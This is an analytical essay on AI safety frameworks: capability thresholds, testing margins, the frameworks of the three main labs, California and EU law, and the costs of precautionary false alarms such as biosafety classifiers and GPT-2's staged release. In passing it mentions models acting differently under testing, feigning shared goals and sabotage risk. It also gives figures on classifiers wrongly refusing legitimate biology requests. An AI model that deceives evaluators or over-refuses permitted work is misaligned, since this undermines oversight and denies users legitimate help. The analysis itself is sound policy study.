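Nobody can run that experiment, so the test has to be something safer. The closest substitute is an uplift study, in which participants do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but these studies are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology, and were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't advise a weapon-maker, but passing them doesn't show that it can.

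This is one reason for a safety margin. If the developer thinks a 50% success rate on the laboratory tasks would be dangerous, it might act at 20%. It also has to decide how often to repeat the test, since a model can improve after release through further training or better tools.

Karnofsky's example has two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in a way that reliably keeps determined users from getting such advice, and it must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A separate team would try to break the first safeguard and approve it only if they failed. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not release or even keep the model.

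Somebody has to decide whether a trigger has been reached. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They are responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety, so the quality of their decision depends on who else can see the evidence and object.

### When tests cannot rule a danger out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model is below a threshold. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, the developer adds the safeguards in such cases and can go without them only if it has evidence that the model is safe.

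Anthropic moved towards this standard in October 2024, when it stopped relying on fixed tests and instead required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from every threshold. Developers applied the standard to biological weapons in 2025. OpenAI applied it to hacking in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in a model called Astra.

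The lower the success rate that would be dangerous, the more attempts it takes to rule it out. If a model fails a task in all of n independent attempts, the true success rate could be as high as roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 20 failures the rate could be about 14%, and it takes about 300 failures to bring that limit down to 1%. An automated test can easily run 300 attempts, but an uplift study in which all 30 novices failed couldn't rule out a success rate of nearly 10%.

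The standard also produces more false alarms as models improve. Once a model passes an easy test, the developer can no longer use that test to show that the model is safe, and the remaining tests are slower and harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automating AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it was required to do only for models above the threshold. This is a sensible compromise when the safeguard is a report, but there is no similarly undemanding way to halt training.

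### The three companies' frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

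| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangers covered** | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI with goals its developers did not intend; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades control |
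| **Early warning** | A judgment based on all the evidence, published every 3 to 6 months | Automated tests, then a closer study if a model scores high enough | Tests with an alert level set below each threshold |
| **What follows** | Safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Security measures, and a reviewed argument for safety before release |
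| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance councils |
| **If rivals are less careful** | No general duty to delay | May lower its own requirements | May not adopt measures that others have not |

Anthropic's list does not include hacking, so a jump in hacking ability would not directly reach any of its thresholds. It could reach one of OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

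Anthropic and OpenAI also require different speedups in their thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed when AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions of "Critical", a new generation of model must arrive in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace must last for several months. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would be near Anthropic's threshold and far below this OpenAI threshold.

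### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy had been a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry list on its own. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said this had not yet happened.

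Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, in which case it will match them. Neither promise applies if one capable rival is careless, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

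The same rewrite tightened other requirements. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would cause the risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must both approve. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed.

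*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The old promise was stronger on paper, but nobody had seen Anthropic keep it when doing so would have meant losing its position.

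OpenAI's 2025 revision was also mixed. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted a new provision that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by that argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the company for covering misaligned models in internal use, but pointed out that the document was a weak commitment because it did not state a level of assurance for the safeguards.

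Google DeepMind did the opposite on persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The February 2025 version had linked some safeguards to whether other companies adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

### Margins, pace and the timing of tests

The time a safety margin gives a developer to act depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer tests every six months, and a model takes three months to go from the trigger level to the dangerous level. If the model reaches the trigger level one month after a test, it becomes dangerous in month four, but the developer doesn't find out until month six. If the model is equally likely to reach the trigger level at any point between tests, there is a 50% chance that a test comes before it becomes dangerous. If the safeguard takes a month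 to install, the chance of having it in place in time falls to one in three.

To guarantee a warning in time to act, the margin has to last at least as long as the interval between tests plus the time needed to respond. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) and a sixfold margin. At least one test would then fall inside the margin, with a further 1.5-fold increase left for the response. At the growth rates that Google DeepMind's researchers estimated in 2025, that increase would take about two months, or about one month if progress doubled in speed.

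Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. It also raised the other limit on the interval between tests from three months of improvements after training to six, because frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones. Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that those in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. The delay hardly matters, but the missing margin is serious because without it nobody could say how much warning the tests would give.

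METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, show how quickly the margin has to grow. The table assumes that safeguards take two months to install, and shows how many times shorter the time horizon that triggers action must be than the dangerous one.

| Tests repeated every | Horizon doubles in 196 days (rate since 2019) | In 89 days (rate since 2024) | In 45 days (hypothetical) |
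|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 6.7 | 44 |

Doubling the pace squares the factor. If a 40-hour horizon were dangerous, a developer that tested twice a year at the hypothetical pace would have to act on any model that could manage tasks of about 54 minutes. Almost every current model would qualify, so the trigger would no longer distinguish between them. With monthly tests, the developer could wait until a model managed tasks of nearly 10 hours.

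When even frequent tests leave too little time to respond, the remaining option is to slow development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of development alongside its rules on releasing dangerous models. A limit on pace would make every other trigger more dependable, because AI would take longer to cross the margin between the trigger and the danger it warns of.

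### Signals other than tests

Developers and regulators can also base a trigger on the computing power used to train a model. A company knows this figure before training starts, so it is the earliest firm measure they have. But a fixed limit soon becomes outdated as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a model could match the abilities that prompted the limit with an eighth of the computing power, and so would not set off the trigger.

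Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, such as chatbots reinforcing users' false beliefs. But they come only after the harm has happened, and only if someone notices it and connects it to AI. Still, a small incident can be a useful warning of a larger one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, as well as the early evidence about Astra, when it explained the company's plans for stronger safeguards.

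Monitoring how customers use a model can reveal misuse before it causes much harm, but only if the monitoring can recognise it. A commentary on Anthropic's latest Risk Report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. A trigger can therefore work as intended while the safeguard behind it has a gap.

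Of these signals, only forecasts can come before the ability exists. Their accuracy has been uneven, and the median forecast for 2025 was furthest off on the hacking test. A developer also benefits from forecasts that let it continue, so a trigger that depends on the developer's own forecasts needs an outside check.

The rule for combining signals matters as much as the choice of signals. Suppose two independent signals each catch 70% of real dangers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless models. Acting when either signal fires catches 91% of the dangers and wrongly flags 19% of the harmless models. Requiring both catches 49% and wrongly flags 1%. A committee that requires both in order to be thorough would therefore miss about half the dangers.

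### Triggers in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic abilities and what they do when a model reaches one. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

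SB 53 doesn't set any capability thresholds of its own. It mainly makes it harder for companies to abandon their commitments quietly. A company that writes a vague framework has little to violate, and one that finds a threshold inconvenient can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can meet the extra duties by following the safety chapter of a code of practice. Under the code, they define tiers of risk for each danger, including at least one that their model has not reached, and estimate when they will reach the next tier. They must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.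 The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code requires more than the California law, and it has already affected what companies track. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets both sets of rules. The document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, one of four dangers that the code requires developers to assess. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped the closely related category of persuasion from its own framework.

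Congress could still override the California law by passing a federal one. Amodei described this as hotly debated in November 2026 and argued that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that states must be free to go further on the most advanced models.

### Tests that run out or understate ability

Some of the tests that the frameworks depend on have become too easy for the models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them. A saturated test can't show that a model is below the threshold, so under the cannot-rule-out standard the developer would add the safeguards. If the developer instead has to determine that a model is above the threshold, it would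 have to rely on judgment.

Developers can replace saturated tests with harder ones, or with records of what AI does inside the company. Both take time, and the records are hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

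Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Users may find better prompts, add tools or train the model further, and models may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The usual remedy is to give skilled testers as much time and money as a real attacker would have, but nobody can be sure this matches every attacker. A smaller problem is that a model may look stronger than it is because it remembers similar questions from its training data.

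### Thresholds that move

Anthropic's definition of its threshold for automated AI research shows how a definition can change as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, the policy described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI sped up research a great deal but other factors slowed progress by as much, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

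Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has been hard to define. The July change fits that aim, because a steady rate may well continue without accelerating. It also took effect one week before the date covered by the company's next assessment. The public version of that assessment said the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. The uncertainty in such estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the threshold would have counted as crossed under the cannot-rule-out standard.

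Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of research.

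Crossing the threshold changed less than its name suggests. Anthropic's plan for this point is mostly security research, closer logging of its AI development, alignment tests and outside review, and some of that work was already under way. The policy requires a delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused general release of new advanced models later that month. Anthropic has always been free to do that without a trigger.

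Some critics think this pattern is general. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the commitments people would have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to rewrite any threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He would like them to honour it anyway, because a commitment adds little if developers keep it only when they still agree with it.

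One argument for allowing thresholds to be revised is that people who write them years ahead will get some wrong. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. The company later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. Keeping a mistaken threshold would mean acting on a false alarm that everyone could foresee. To allow corrections without inviting abuse, a developer could apply a new definition only to models it has not yet tested and have someone outside the company approve it.

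### Whether tests would catch a sudden step

Mowshowitz's doubt about biological tests is harder to answer with better rules. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model to work on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

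He objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as reaching the threshold, so readers could not tell how close the model was. He also said that although each model does somewhat better than the last, someone may one day find a way round the models' remaining weaknesses. He was not convinced that the method would "catch that day in advance".

The figures show why he might be right. The labour the model saved nearly doubled between the two versions, while feasibility stayed low. If poor judgment is the main thing that keeps the plans from working, further gains in speed won't make them dangerous, but better judgment could do so quickly, and a trend line through past scores would give little sign of it. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

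Publishing the critical score before the test would meet the first objection with almost no downside. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper proposes a kind of experiment, meant to help design cheaper tests, that partly answers the second. Researchers give novices access to a human expert, who stands in for a future model, and observe where the expert's help makes the difference. Anthropic could do something similar by pairing Mythos 5.2 with a specialist who supplies only the judgment it lacks. If the plans then became feasible, the company would know that the model needed only that ability to reach the threshold, and could set a trigger on it. If the plans remained poor, there would be other obstacles too. The specialist can only make up for weaknesses that the testers have already identified, so the experiment would not reveal a route to the weapon that no expert had thought of.

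## The cost of unnecessary action

A developer that adds safeguards whenever its tests can't rule out a danger will sometimes guard against one that isn't there. These false alarms do the least damage when the safeguard is narrow and easy to withdraw. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block about one request in 2,000. By contrast, the American government's 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole country against a flu epidemic that never came cost more than $200 million and caused some deaths.

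### Six kinds of cost

A false alarm can deprive people of benefits for years. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes how American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies seemed to show harm in animals, and approved no further uses of irradiation until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10% of poultry would save up to $50 million a year. The caution probably cost less than that, because producers could prevent food poisoning in other ways, such as better hygiene, and many shoppers did not want irradiated food.

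Some measures hurt people who have done nothing wrong. AI detectors have flagged honest students' essays, and chatbot filters have blocked legitimate questions.

Precautions also take money and staff time. The 1976 vaccination campaign cost federal, state and local agencies at least $124 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, many from people who said the vaccine had injured them. The lawsuits probably cost the government another $100 million.

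Rules can outlast the reason for them. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that saccharin does not affect people in the same way, but Congress did not repeal the requirement until 2000.

Large firms may gain an advantage from regulation, since they can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more customers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated. That law addressed a real problem, but an unnecessary AI rule could also make a market more concentrated.

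Finally, people may ignore later warnings after a false alarm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Nobody has a similar figure for AI, where warnings are fewer and more varied.

### The evidence behind the 2025 biological safeguards

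Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below Anthropic's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but it had improved on some related tests. Anthropic therefore decided, before it had test results for its next top model, to add safeguards to that model whether or not it turned out to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to be ready before the need arose and expected to need practice.

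When Claude Opus 4 was ready in May 2025, the most direct evidence came from a small trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the first group an average score of 25% and the second 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would increase it significantly.

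The result was therefore on the acceptable side, but both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, Claude could have improved the plans by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, so the trial was too small to show whether the model was acceptable or dangerous.

Results from other tests were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had reached the threshold, and 0.72 on the other. Biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than its predecessor. Every plan in the trial also contained a critical failure.

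Anthropic released the model with the stronger protections although it had not determined that the model needed them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

OpenAI made much the same decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The company acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model did no better than its predecessors on questions about failed virology experiments and was worse than the typical PhD scientist at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent*, also found that the model performed much like earlier models such as o3.

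The clearest improvement was in finding obscure information. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven specialists who tried ChatGPT agent on potentially dangerous tasks rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found mistakes that could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

OpenAI mainly argued that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a developer that only compares each model with the one before could cross any threshold without seeing a large step, which is a good reason not to wait for one. But the same argument applies to every later model that is at least as capable, so the safeguards will stay unless somebody devises a test that can show a model is below the threshold. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.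 In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision because OpenAI had acted without definitive evidence.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The company was concerned more about help with a long series of steps than about single facts anyone can look up, so it concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It also paid outsiders to look for these jailbreaks and searched past conversations for signs of misuse.

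More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the weights. These controls took staff time, but they protect the company's most valuable property, so they would have been useful even if biological misuse had never been a risk.

*GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a similar list of safeguards from OpenAI. The list included training the model to refuse some requests that have both peaceful and harmful uses, always-on classifiers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and action against users who break the rules.

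The best figures on refusals come from Anthropic's classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested a research version on 5,000 real conversations, and it refused an additional 19, or 0.38%. By January 2026, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a newer version refused 0.05% of customers' requests, or 500 per million.

Neither figure separates wrongful refusals from justified ones, but most of the refusals were probably wrongful because so few people want to build a biological weapon. If one request in a million came from such a person and the classifier caught it, the other 499 refusals would be false alarms.

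The average also doesn't show which users are refused. Suppose that one request in 200 concerns the type of biology that the classifiers screen for, and that all refusals occur on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then block 10% of them, and a rate of 0.38% would block 76%. The refusals would affect vaccine researchers every day without ever affecting programmers.

Anthropic can exempt organisations from some of the blocking. To qualify, an organisation needs an established relationship with the company, proof that it is legitimate, basic security and a record of following the rules. A large drug company can probably meet these conditions more easily than a new biotechnology firm or a student, so the exemptions reduce the total burden but leave small users with a larger share of it.

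The safeguards also need less computing than they used to. The research version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and in May 2025 Anthropic described the overhead only as "moderate". The newer system runs a check that takes very little computing on every conversation, with a full classifier as a second stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the new system's overhead as 3.5% relative to the previous system. If this means 3.5% of the computing the older classifiers used, and if those used about as much as the research version, the new safeguards add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

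Protection does not seem to have weakened. Testers found no universal jailbreak that drew answers to all eight target questions at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Part of the improvement presumably came from running the earlier classifiers on real traffic. If so, starting early made the safeguards less burdensome for later models, a benefit even if Claude Opus 4 never needed them.

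### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether these models could help novices in a laboratory came in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4. The safety classifiers were off.

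Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Participants received no procedures and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

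Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. The models were less helpful with assembling DNA because they often suggested wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

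Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect, slightly lowered the chance of success, or more than doubled it.

The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

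It is also unclear whether a real attacker would get more or less help from AI than these students did. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and it broke the work into separate tasks, so it left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. But a determined person could work more than four hours a day, continue beyond eight weeks and become better at using AI than the students in the AI group, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

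Other studies have measured how well people plan or answer questions, not whether they can do the work. The research institute RAND had teams plan biological attacks using models from 2023. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. Zhang and colleagues gave novices a range of computer-based biology problems in a study published the same month as the laboratory trial.

| What people did | AI models | Result |
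|---|---|---|
| Planned a biological attack (RAND) | 2023 models | No significant difference |
| Answered questions about making a biological threat (OpenAI) | GPT-4 | Accuracy rose by 0.25 points out of 10 for students and 0.88 for experts; neither was significant |
| Wrote a plan to acquire a weapon (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4 | 63% with AI, 25% without |
| Solved biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | Several recent models | About four times as accurate with AI |
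| Completed core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Mid-2025 models | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

These studies used different tasks and scoring, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that AI became much more useful for planning between 2023 and 2025, while its help at the laboratory bench remained modest. This may be because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing, or because novices can't tell when a model is wrong. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was unsure how much of a barrier tacit knowledge was, and that some experts thought others exaggerated the barrier.

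In August 2026, after the trial, OpenAI still treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as having "High" biological capability and applied the associated safeguards.

### Judging a precaution afterwards

The laboratory trial's result is too weak to prove that the 2025 safeguards were a false alarm. Suppose someone in May 2025 had given a 30% probability to Claude Opus 4 tripling a novice's odds of success. If a trial with a 73% chance of detecting such an effect, and a 5% chance of finding one by mistake, then found nothing significant, that probability should fall to about 11%. If the concern was a doubling of the odds, which the trial would probably have missed, it should fall only to about 22%. The actual result is somewhat more reassuring than this calculation implies, because slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.

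Even a trial that had ruled out any effect would not have shown that Anthropic decided badly, because whether it was right to act depends on how the evidence it had in May 2025 compared with the burden of the safeguards. At that time, specialists were worried, the results of a planning trial were compatible with both safety and danger, and the company had no large laboratory study.

The basic threshold gives a rough check. Suppose the safeguards cost Anthropic and its users $50 million a year, a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, and the safeguards would prevent half of the risk that the model added. They would be worth their cost if the model would otherwise raise the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Claude Opus 4 did that, because a laboratory trial of how much a model helps can't show how many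 people would try to build a weapon.

The results also described old models by the time anyone could use them. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper came out six months later. A company that removed its safeguards in February 2026 because of the trial would have been relying on evidence about models that were no longer its best.

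This argument could excuse any precaution indefinitely. If a stronger model is always coming, no reassuring result will count against the safeguards. The remedy is to say in advance which result would lead to their removal. Anthropic set a limit of 2.8 times for its planning trial, but it applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model scored below that limit. This was reasonable for such a small trial, but it leaves unclear what result would have been good enough.

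The 1976 flu vaccination campaign was a defensible precaution with avoidable faults. In January a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the campaign was worth its price as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%. Officials had some reason to think it was higher, because in their experience no new strain had appeared without causing a major epidemic.

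The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then there had been 107 reported cases and six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

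It is easier to criticise the officials for the options they neglected. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would still have cost much of the money but would have avoided the injuries. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of the suggestion. Some officials thought distribution would take too long, and they may have been right. During the 1957 pandemic, doctors had used only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But early studies in six volunteers and in monkeys suggested the new virus was mild, which made waiting more attractive.

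### GPT-2's staged release

The best-known alleged false alarm in AI is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 not to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

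There is a strong case that this was a false alarm, at least about harm from GPT-2 itself. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and no wave of GPT-2 disinformation followed the full release. This evidence is unusually good because few developers ever remove a safeguard and see what happens. Withholding the model could not have worked for long anyway. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

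Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 to get publicity. People still bring up the episode when a company says a new model is too dangerous to release, so it may have made later warnings less credible.

Defenders reply that OpenAI never said it was certain of harm. It described the decision as an experiment in how to release such models and promised to discuss it again within six months. During the delay, outside researchers studied whether people found the text believable and whether software could detect it. In one survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. The concern still had some basis, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

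The concern also made more sense for later models. When OpenAI introduced the much stronger GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let customers use the model only through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse. GPT-2 did little harm, but that was no evidence that its successors would be harmless.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, but it did little harm because researchers waited less than nine months for the full model and could use smaller versions in the meantime. OpenAI's main mistake was to announce the danger so prominently when it had little evidence and knew others could reproduce the work.

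### How common are false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators have acted against environmental and health risks that turned out not to exist. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. The cases break down as follows.

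| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Somebody raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
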